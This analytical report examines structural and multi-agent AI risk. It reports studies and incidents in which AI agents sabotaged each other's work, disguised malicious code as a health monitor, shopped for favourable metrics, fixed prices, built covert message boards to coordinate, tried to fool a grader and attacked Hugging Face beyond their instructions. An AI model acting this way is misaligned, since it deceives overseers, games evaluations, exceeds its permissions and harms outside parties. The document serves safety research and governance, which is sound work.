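Google DeepMind's definition of a structural risk assumes that people have "plenty of time to counteract it". A few months before that agenda appeared, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose their influence while the time was passing. In outline, their argument is:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without people's work and judgement.
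2. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people, and deliberate steering will lose force as well.
3. Competition will push companies and states to make the change, and those that refuse will lose out to those that don't.
4. These institutions influence each other, so a loss of influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the rest.
5. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to shape their future, even if each AI system does what its owner asks.

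Institutions have always depended on people, which makes the dependence easy to overlook. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and most people's spending money comes from this income. Governments rely on their citizens' taxes and on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a heavily automated state to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less reason to answer to its citizens.

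In the second year of Case A, a strike by the finance ministry's staff would delay the budget, so ministers would have to listen to them. By the twelfth year, a strike would make little difference. If the government by then collected most of its revenue from automated companies, it would also lose less by neglecting everyone else. The country would have lost its skilled staff, and citizens would have much less power to demand new ones.

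Kulveit and colleagues also explain why taxing AI profits to pay an income to people who have lost their jobs may backfire. The payments would protect their living standards but move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The country may also be growing richer very quickly, which would make it hard to persuade anyone that something is wrong.

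This is a good answer to Google DeepMind's reasoning about time, since fifteen years help only if people can still change course in the later ones. But the early years could still be useful, because workers, voters and legislatures have nearly all their influence when the change begins, and official statistics already include some of the warning signs, such as labour's share of national income. *Gradual Disempowerment* responds that people might fail to notice and coordinate, which is a weaker claim than saying they couldn't.

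*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who give similar accounts, assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Unrest or a collapse in consumer spending might well interrupt it. But an interruption would matter less in Case A, which does not depend on very advanced systems.

It is harder to say who should act on the argument. Kulveit and colleagues call for work from economists, political scientists, sociologists and others, and admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. They also want technical research, such as measuring how much influence people have lost. Their argument removes one of Google DeepMind's reasons for leaving the risk out, but a reader could accept every step of it and still conclude that universities or governments should do most of the work.

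### Agents that are safe on their own

Hammond and colleagues make a narrower claim that gives developers more to do. Agents that each pass every test alone can still fail together, so testing them individually cannot show that a group is safe. How agents interact depends partly on how developers train and connect them, so part of the remedy is technical. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, builds on this work and recommends better tests of agents in groups, unique identifiers for agents, common communication protocols and limits on what agents may access.

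A developer might reply that better models will learn to work together without special attention, as Hammond and colleagues themselves expect for miscoordination. Hu, Yan and colleagues tested this idea in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025), using 41 open-weight models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. They compared the models' scores on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and coding, with their scores on tests of understanding other people's beliefs and emotions, and on 198 questions about coordination games.

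Among Qwen models with roughly 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the ordinary tests rose from 23 per cent in the first generation to 64 per cent in Qwen3. Accuracy on understanding others rose only from 44 to 55 per cent, and accuracy on coordination had barely moved by Qwen2.5, staying between 20 and 35 per cent.

These models date from 2023 to 2025 and are much weaker than the best current ones, and written questions about coordination are a poor substitute for live interaction. The results still count against assuming that models will learn to cooperate as a by-product. They don't show developers how to make agents safe together, because Hu and colleagues measured ability. Predicting other agents well could help an agent avoid collisions with them, but also fix prices with them.

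### General ability spread across a network

Most safety methods assume that the first AGI will be a single system that one company builds and can test. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI".

Their example is a financial report that no single agent in the group could produce. One agent divides up the job. It asks a second to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends. The first agent then combines the results.

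Companies have an economic reason to work this way, because the best model costs too much for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Common protocols help agents find and hire one another, and the network grows denser as connecting agents gets easier. General ability might build up gradually or jump when someone introduces a better coordinating agent. People could also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the goals. AGI would then exist without anyone having decided to build it, and it might go unnoticed at first.

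The 2025 agenda assumes that dangerous capabilities will appear in centrally developed models, where a company can install safeguards. A capability that arises when other companies combine a developer's models would not fit that assumption. It would also weaken the agenda's rule for deferring risks, which depends on developers foreseeing dangerous capabilities, because a developer that measures only its own models might miss it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that have begun to work together permanently.

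They propose four layers of safeguards, in the hope that one will work where another fails. The table applies them to Case B.

| Layer | Examples | Likely effect in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Circuit breakers that slow or halt trading between agents when activity surges; a small charge on each interaction; verified identities that link agents to their legal owners | Could slow the orders and cancellations early on, if the agents traded through a market with these rules |
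| Safety of each agent | Alignment, resistance to malicious instructions, reliable shutdown | Little, because the agents already behaved as their owners wished |
| Monitoring | Live tracking of risk across the network, independent human overseers, tools for reconstructing what happened | Could reveal the rush while it was building |
| Regulation | Liability for collective harm, insurance, common standards | Could make owners pay more for agents that cancel contracts too readily |

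Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with their proposal. They would like agents to trade inside a controlled environment, cut off from real finance and infrastructure, but an agent that buys solvent is useful only if its purchases are real. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate. Agents might also learn to stay just below the level that triggers a circuit breaker, so the proposal includes hidden and changing triggers. Still, they think regulating visible transactions could prove easier than aligning a single opaque, very capable system.

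Sceptics of the patchwork idea can point to how quickly single models are improving. Tomašev and colleagues support the idea partly by noting that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that would take a person more than three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more in May 2026. If one model can write the whole financial report, nobody needs a network of models to do it, although using cheap specialists would still save money. Tomašev and colleagues argue that their safeguards would be useful even if AGI arrived as a single system, because several such systems would soon be interacting.

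The paper is a research proposal by five Google DeepMind researchers and does not change the company's policy. It weakens Shah and colleagues' argument that structural risks often need separate solutions, because it uses one set of mechanisms against several kinds of harm between agents. But it supports another of their reasons, since most of its market rules would need an operator or regulator with authority over many companies' agents.

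### What tests of a single model miss

Goemans and colleagues apply a similar argument to safety frameworks. Frameworks that test a model before release work best if training has largely fixed what the model can do. Other people can now add a good deal afterwards, in ways that Goemans and colleagues call non-model gains:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computing power on each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).
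- **Systems gain** comes from building tools or other agents around a model. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.
- **Asset gain** comes from giving a model something its developer does not have, such as classified data.

These additions are often cheap, and anyone can copy a good published method for building tools around a model. A developer cannot try every combination before release. Goemans and colleagues want developers to ask what a person could get a model to do with given resources and time, and to retest released models when outsiders find better methods. They conclude that rules are needed both for models and for the companies, cloud services and agents that use them.

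They also consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what a system can do, since systems like Big Sleep relied on models at or near the frontier. They agree that model testing should continue, but expect it to achieve less as more people gain access to capable models. Frameworks already account for some of what is built around a model, as when OpenAI tests a model with strong supporting software.

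Most of these gains concern a person who builds a better weapon or hacking tool around one model. They are a reason to improve tests for misuse, which frameworks already cover, but they would not bring Case B into the frameworks. Goemans and colleagues come closer to Case B with "diffusion effects", which arise when many people deploy AI systems that interact. Examples include a cascade through financial markets or other connected systems, and a hidden flaw that spreads because everyone uses the same few models. They say these effects are harder to forecast than the gains from extra computing power, and that even establishing a baseline is difficult.

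Allan Dafoe co-authored this paper, the agenda that excluded structural risks, and the 2019 essay that proposed the structural perspective.

### What a developer could do by itself

Several of the proposals need a regulator or an agreement between companies, but a developer could start on some of them alone:

- It could test its agents in groups before release, including with models from other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have already collaborated on alignment evaluations.
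- It could give each agent that runs on its models an identifier that other agents can check and that leads back to a responsible customer.
- It could slow its own agents automatically when their orders or cancellations surge, and ask a person to look.
- It could publish statistics on how often customers let its systems act without human approval. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and developers have data on usage that no statistics office has.

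These steps would only partly work. In Case B, a developer whose models ran a third of the agents could slow those agents, but the others might then buy up the remaining stock. Group tests would have more lasting value, because they might show all three developers that agents which cancel contracts within the hour are dangerous in a shortage. In Case A, the usage statistics would not stop the handover, but they would give voters and legislators a sign of it while they still had the influence to respond.

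### Competence, legitimacy and diluted effort

The argument that developers lack the competence is most convincing for slow harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk involving many agents. In the pathway it models, AI displaces workers until many people cannot afford basic needs, and much of the risk management has to happen "downstream", in how society adopts AI and supports those people. An AI company has no special skill in designing welfare systems or deciding which choices a minister must make in person. But developers of purchasing agents probably understand better than anyone how those agents will respond to a sudden price rise, so the argument does not excuse them from working on Case B.

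Legitimacy is a harder question. A circuit breaker that protects hospitals might also leave a factory without materials, and someone has to decide which matters more. If Google DeepMind ran the market in which its rivals' agents traded, it would gain power over those rivals. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture any such central system. Goemans and colleagues add that licensing may favour established companies. Kulveit and colleagues' point about shifted burdens also applies, because a company that took on protecting human influence would gain considerable influence itself. Competitors who agreed to slow down automation together might also break competition law.

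These are good reasons for a company not to write rules for others, but they don't apply to testing its own agents or publishing what it finds. Developers could also propose technical standards for agents, such as identifiers and circuit breakers, and leave governments to decide whether to make them compulsory. They could do this in a forum similar to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which Critch and Krueger mention and which develops the internet's protocols by rough consensus, without a formal hierarchy.

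The remaining objection is that new work would take people and attention from work on misuse and misalignment. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that spreading governance over many approaches too early could waste effort, but argue that waiting until tests of models have clearly failed is riskier. Shah's point that a company can do only a few things for safety at a time supports the objection.

However, developers have a commercial reason to make each system do what its customer wants, and much less reason to study how different customers' systems interact. An additional researcher might therefore achieve more by studying these interactions. This argument is weaker when the alternative is research on deceptive models, which customers may not ask for either. Testing groups of systems before release would compete with other evaluations for staff and computing power, but publishing usage statistics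 would take very little from the people who work on deception.

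## Whether making each system safe prevents harm from their interaction

Hammond and colleagues argued in 2025 that agents that each pass every test alone can still fail together, but most of their evidence came from small simulations and older pricing software. Better evidence came in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face. More came in August, when Anthropic published experiments in which copies of its Claude models worked, traded and fought with one another.

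Whether these cases count as structural depends partly on what "system" means. Under Google DeepMind's counterfactual test, a harm is structural if no change to one person, one system or its controls would have prevented it. If a system is one running copy of a model, many of these harms look structural, because changing that copy would not have stopped the others. If a system is the model that all the copies share, far fewer do, because the developer can change every copy at once by retraining the model.

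### Three copies with incompatible orders

Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It gave three copies of the same model a computer each and told them to rewrite one application's server software, each in a different new programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times per model.

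Copies of every model soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other out of accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. One copy of Opus 4.8 planned to pass off its sabotage program as a system health monitor.

The fights between copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce in 98 per cent of runs, with all three copies agreeing to stand down or settle the matter some other way. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking out the others or with no settlement after four hours. In many of the runs that reached a truce, the copies apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code and asked a person to intervene.

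Mythos 5 behaved less well than the 98 per cent figure suggests, because in some runs one copy won by force and only then undid the damage and made peace. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. A lockout that is harmless on a test server could do a lot of damage on a hospital's.

If one of the three copies had stopped at the start and asked for instructions, the other two would probably have gone on fighting, so changing one copy would not have prevented the conflict. The sabotage, however, is ordinary misalignment. No user had asked for malicious code, and the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 suggests that such behaviour can vary greatly between models.

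Even without the sabotage, three agents that kept replacing each other's work would leave the application without a settled language, and somebody would have to decide which order to follow. Anthropic had issued all three orders and could have withdrawn two of them, as a manager could inside a company. If three firms sharing a platform had issued the orders, perhaps nobody would have that authority, and the conflict would be structural.

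In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a performance contest and let the winner keep the application. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The losing copies conceded gracefully, which meant abandoning what their users had asked for. A customer might not want an agent that drops an order because of a bargain with a rival's agent, and could switch to one less willing to concede. The truce rate therefore shows what a model can do when no customer is pressing it to hold out.

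### Harm without a broken rule

The sabotage experiment is a poor test of whether safe agents can fail together, because the agents were not behaving safely. Two of Anthropic's simpler experiments are more informative, since the agents in them more or less followed their instructions.

The case in the study that comes closest to a structural harm involved agents that managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They began requesting places about 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Frequent requests are sensible for any single agent, because an agent that sent fewer would probably have got fewer jobs through. Ordering extra stock was similarly sensible for each manufacturer's agent in Case B, where forty such agents caused a medical shortage in an afternoon. If all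 the agents run on one company's model, that company can teach them to wait. If they come from several developers, each developer has a reason to let the others teach their agents to wait first.

Anthropic attributes such failures to similarity, because copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choices, including bad ones. When 30 agents started a programming project together, 18 of them picked the same name for their line of work. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray, the agents settled on one strategy and all betrayed at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models, but a quirk that looks harmless in one copy is still worth testing in fifty copies.

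In the other experiment, on collusion, three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profits. In this setup, known as a Bertrand game, competition should push prices down towards cost because buyers go to the cheapest seller. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one said that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all the direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

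These two results belong in different classes. Agreements to fix prices are illegal in most countries, so a developer can train an agent to refuse them as part of obeying the law. Copying a competitor's public price is generally legal, so every agent could serve its owner within the law while buyers paid too much. One seller could break this pattern by undercutting the rest, so the harm is not structural on a literal reading of Google DeepMind's definition. But the seller has little reason to try, because the others could match the lower price in the next round.

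The pricing experiment is limited because it used a simulated market and agents from one model family, and copies of a model may be unusually good at predicting each other. Anthropic describes the tendency but doesn't give a rate for each model or report whether an instruction to obey competition law would have made a difference. The study of German petrol stations examined a real market, but its evidence of collusion is only indirect.

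Some group failures are hard to fix by adjusting each agent, because two desirable traits conflict. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four informants, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. In another test, groups of four agents discussed a choice such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew pointed to the wrong answer, and the facts only one agent knew pointed to the right one. Over 400 discussions per model, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and the other models between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

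Making agents more suspicious would help them resist a liar, but it would also make them more likely to ignore an honest colleague with unusual information. Anthropic points out that people manage this balance with reputations, courts and peer review, none of which AI agents have yet. It concludes that good coordination does not follow automatically from intelligence or from aligning each agent. The conclusion is reasonable, but Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a better model may be able to work out for itself whom to trust.

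A programming task gave less encouraging results for newer models. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a computer game. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided clashes, but mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared work and finished it.

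### The attack on Hugging Face

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face and reached some of its production systems.

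These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators, from METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

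The trouble began with tasks that had no legitimate solution. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. Agents that could not succeed honestly looked for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, wrote that the agents had found a general way to produce the answers within four hours. They could have passed by submitting these answers, but the paper describing the test had led them to believe that an automated grader would check how they had obtained each one. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

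The two reports disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Of the 100 agents they examined that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader, 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the grader was the main motive for roughly 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

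The difference affects how one classifies the attack. The solution to a task helps only the agents working on that task, whereas a way to fool the grader would help all of them, so the investigators' account makes the attack look more like a joint project. Their numbers are rough, though, because the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, and they had GPT-5.6 Sol sort them without checking the sorting in detail. The model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

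### The case for ordinary misalignment

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The transcripts support this. Many agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their instructions, and a few limited what they did for ethical reasons, but most carried on. Knowingly going beyond instructions in this way is misalignment in Google DeepMind's sense, regardless of how many other agents do the same.

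Single agents had behaved similarly before. In May, an agent that could not open some files it needed tried to get round its restrictions. A few days later, another used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour, and that agents probed forbidden parts of the environment more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI also trains its models to work with helper agents through an official tool, and it thinks this taught them that cooperation is rewarded, even through channels it had not provided. A developer could discover all of this by studying how one model trains.

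OpenAI's evidence also suggests that safeguards on individual agents help. In early tests, agents were more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions OpenAI uses for customers. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. But OpenAI has an interest in this finding, and its agreement with the outside investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. Making each agent less likely to attack also might not reduce the danger from a group proportionally, since one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

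OpenAI also had chances to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents using a shared software store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the store broke down on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board.

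The attack was not structural by the counterfactual definition, because OpenAI owned the agents, the training and the controls, and better choices about any of these would probably have prevented it. Removing one agent would not have been enough, since agents had built message boards in May and another board was already running five hours before the one they used for the attack. That makes the incident multi-agent, like the warehouse robots that jam an aisle because they share a program, but one company could still correct it.

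### The case for a failure of the group

Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task so that others could learn from the outcome. One coordinating agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and had others recruit volunteers from those whose time was running out. When one volunteer hesitated to give up the rest of its budget, another agent argued that the volunteer had already ruined its own chances and that the information would help hundreds, and the volunteer apparently agreed.

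Agents also came to treat the group as an authority. One asked for consent before emailing a real researcher to request data, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulative. Another justified continuing the attack on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none tried. Testing a single agent would show its willingness to cheat, but would not reveal recruitment, pressure or deference to a group.

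The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* emphasises that the agents became more capable by using discoveries that others had posted. As further evidence, it cites an Anthropic experiment in which 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 software flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. The comparison favours the group because it processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere, while each separate agent had a fixed area. Within those areas, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. However, only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the group did find flaws that the separate agents missed.

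Redwood Research argues that coordination of this kind could do lasting harm even if no agent plans far ahead. Bad habits could spread into later models, or a group could weaken a company's security and leave behind a permanent foothold. In a possible early example from OpenAI's report, the company's research model trained during a period when agents were already using an unsanctioned message board, and serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the model's training runs. Harm that builds up over months without any agent intending it looks more like a structural risk. For now, though, it would happen inside one company, which could retrain the model or start again from an earlier one.

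Wijk and colleagues also mention improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, so the problem is probably not limited to OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. That view is compatible with both accounts, since prevention could also require better alignment of each agent or better oversight of groups.

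The ordinary account better explains what caused the attack, because agents that stayed within their tasks would have had no reason to attack anyone, however many of them there were. But the group account is a better guide to what developers need to test. The agents went further together than they probably would have separately, and OpenAI did not understand this until afterwards. The incident is therefore weak evidence that safe agents become dangerous together, and much better evidence that testing agents one by one can make them look safer than they are.

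Better communication helps agents achieve their shared goals, which may not be good for anyone else. Anthropic suggests a shared forum, where agents could agree on rules, as a remedy for the overloaded queue. But the pricing agents used a private channel to raise prices, and OpenAI's agents used theirs to organise an attack.

### What would settle the point

None of these results covers the situation in dispute, in which agents from several developers each behave well and serve different owners. In the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's sabotage experiment, the agents were misbehaving individually. In the queue and pricing experiments they mostly were not, but they all came from one developer.

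An experiment could create that situation. Researchers would take models from several developers and keep only those that stay within their instructions when they work alone, including on impossible tasks. They would give the agents lawful but partly competing aims in a simulated market with limited stock, as in Case B, and measure the harm to buyers and others outside the trade. They could then compare:

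- the same agents with no way to influence one another;
- a mixed group in which only one developer has trained its agents to consider the effect on others;
- a mixed group in which every developer has done so;
- the original group under a market rule, such as a limit on how quickly agents may cancel contracts.

If the original group did hardly any harm, developers could reasonably expect that making each system safe would make their interaction safe, and they would lose little by leaving the subject out of their agendas. If one developer's extra training removed most of the harm, the problem would be multi-agent, but a single company could fix it. If the harm remained while every agent obeyed its owner and the law, and fell only when all the developers acted or somebody imposed the market rule, the excluded class would be real. A simulation would test the claim directly, though it would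 still leave doubts about real markets. Anthropic's April 2026 study of agent teams was a step towards such a test, but the agents in each team shared a goal.

OpenAI could repeat the test behind the Hugging Face attack in a sealed copy of the environment, giving two sets of agents the same tasks and total computing power but letting only one set exchange messages. If the isolated agents tried to attack outside systems about as often as the others, the message board made little difference. If they rarely tried, interaction between the agents mattered a good deal, even though each agent was willing to break rules. Repeating the test with a model trained not to cheat would show whether agents with better habits still misbehave once they can talk to each other.

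The Decoder reported that METR also wants outside investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address its causes. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover these questions, so OpenAI's own analysis is the main evidence on them.

None of these experiments would provide much evidence about Case A, the fifteen-year handover to obedient AI systems, because the systems in it never clash or break a rule.

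## Which institutions have taken up the excluded risks

Someone would have to fund experiments on how different companies' agents behave together, and someone with authority over those companies would have to act on the results. Google DeepMind left structural risks out of its agenda partly because it thought a developer was badly placed to deal with them. It may be right, but a better-placed institution won't necessarily deal with them either.

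Four measures help show whether an institution has taken up a risk: its mandate, its budget for the subject, its published work and its power. A mandate is a job given to it by law, a government or its founders. Published work means research, tests or guidance that others can use. Power means the ability to make AI developers, or companies that deploy AI agents, change what they do. An institution may rate highly on one measure and still have little effect, such as a charity that spends millions but has no say over anybody's products, or a regulator that never uses its wide powers on this subject. Multi-agent risk has attracted much more attention than the slower harms to society, so the two should be assessed separately.

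### Research money for interacting agents

Google is helping to pay for outside research on multi-agent risk. On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a research fund with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder; the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, supported it. The fund is worth up to $10 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Researchers anywhere could apply by 9 August for grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million.

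The fund covers agents built and deployed by many different organisations, a situation that most developers' tests miss. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders observe that most groups of agents still work for a single owner, but that more mixed groups are starting to appear. Citing Hammond and colleagues, they conclude that work on the safety of individual models alone is not enough. *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice of the call from the Israeli university Technion, lists three recent papers as its inspiration, beginning with "Distributional AGI Safety" by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

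Google DeepMind's researchers helped define a subject that the company is now paying outsiders to study. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) described the company's focus over the past decade as making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. A month later, the company's main technical safety team still listed no work on agents with different owners.

This arrangement supports the company's view of how to divide the work. University researchers can test several companies' agents side by side without seeming to favour one, and can publish results that a developer might prefer not to release. But a grant does not give them access to a developer's training records or logs of how customers' agents behave. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to work on OpenAI's premises to get that kind of evidence. A grant also gives nobody authority over a company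 that ignores the findings. Projects chosen after an August deadline are unlikely to publish much before 2027.

### Governments and standards bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and does research for the government, but it cannot block a release. In research relevant to multi-agent risk, the institute studied software tools that agents find and use through a common protocol, and found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, cite this as early evidence that agents are starting to build the environment in which other agents work.

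The US National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, and treated threats from interacting agents as a separate subject. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity were among those that replied. OpenAI argued that an incident can result from the order and combination of an agent's actions even if no single safeguard fails. Perplexity asked for more research on measuring how agents interact in realistic settings. The institute plans to publish guidance on security controls that will also cover multi-agent systems.

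Other governments have published similar advice. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, warns that coordination between agents can have unpredictable results and asks organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. A Chinese standards committee has listed threats such as errors that spread from agent to agent, deadlock between agents and overloaded resources. Joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in several countries also warns of cascading failures.

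Most of this work treats multi-agent risk as a problem of security or reliability, which suits bodies whose job is to protect computer systems. It helps a company stop a hijacked agent from infecting others. It does much less to address Case B, which involved no attacker and no agent exceeding its limits. In that case, forty manufacturers' purchasing agents turned a one-day plant closure into a shortage of medical equipment. The standards are also mostly voluntary.

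The European Union has much more power over developers. Its AI Act places legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how they can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. Signatories must always assess four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four areas. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and keep assessing risks after they release a model.

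The AI Act uses "systemic" for large harms that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely, which is different from "structural". A signatory could include a cascade among purchasing agents in its own list of systemic risks, but the code does not name such a cascade. The developer would have to raise it unprompted, and its duty to reduce the risk would cover only its own model. Case B involved models from three developers. The European Commission might eventually ask all three the same question, which no developer could do by itself.

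### Who can act when agents meet

The most detailed public account of who should handle multi-agent risk is a report by Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The report, funded by Australia's federal industry department, came out on 10 August 2026. It is mainly for organisations that use agents, but also for policymakers and researchers. Reid and colleagues focus on how much common authority exists over any two agents that interact, and they sort the answers into three tiers. The table applies each tier to a version of Case B.

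| Tier | What the agents have in common | Who can act | Case B in this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | All forty factories belong to one group, which pauses its agents and shares out the stock |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared rules and systems | The factories buy through one marketplace, which can delay cancellations or halt trading |
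| Open environment | No central authority | Each organisation for its own agents, and volunteers who build common standards | Each factory can restrain only its own agent |

Under singular governance, an organisation can change any of its agents, but the agents can still fail together. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, for example when one agent withheld information or misread another's message. They recommend that agents exchange fixed forms instead of free text. An insurer's agent could send another agent the claim number, date and amount, and software could check that nothing was missing. The Hugging Face attack mostly belongs in this tier because OpenAI ran all the attacking agents, even though the victim was another company.

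Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can leave this tier without noticing. A shop may design a service agent for human customers and then find that some customers have sent their own agents. The shop's software would be unchanged, but it would now be dealing with agents the shop does not control.

Federated governance needs an agreement between organisations and usually some shared technology. Reid and colleagues compare it with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine although it involves two national regulators, because both countries follow common international rules. Some commercial systems already come close to this. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, although the suppliers still use people. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, thirteen banks improved their fraud detection by sharing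 patterns without sharing customers' data.

An example in the report shows why an organisation may need its partners' help to correct an error in this tier. A buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on computer hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new figure. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could have prevented the problem by requiring both agents to confirm the terms just before the deal or by allowing a cooling-off period.

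Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unknown agent in an open environment as possibly hostile, because nobody can vouch for it. An organisation can give its own agent a very narrow job, which makes the agent safer but less useful, or it can join others in voluntary standards for identifying and checking agents. Payment companies have started on the second option. Since January 2026, some Australian bank customers have been able to let an AI agent pay through Mastercard, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase.

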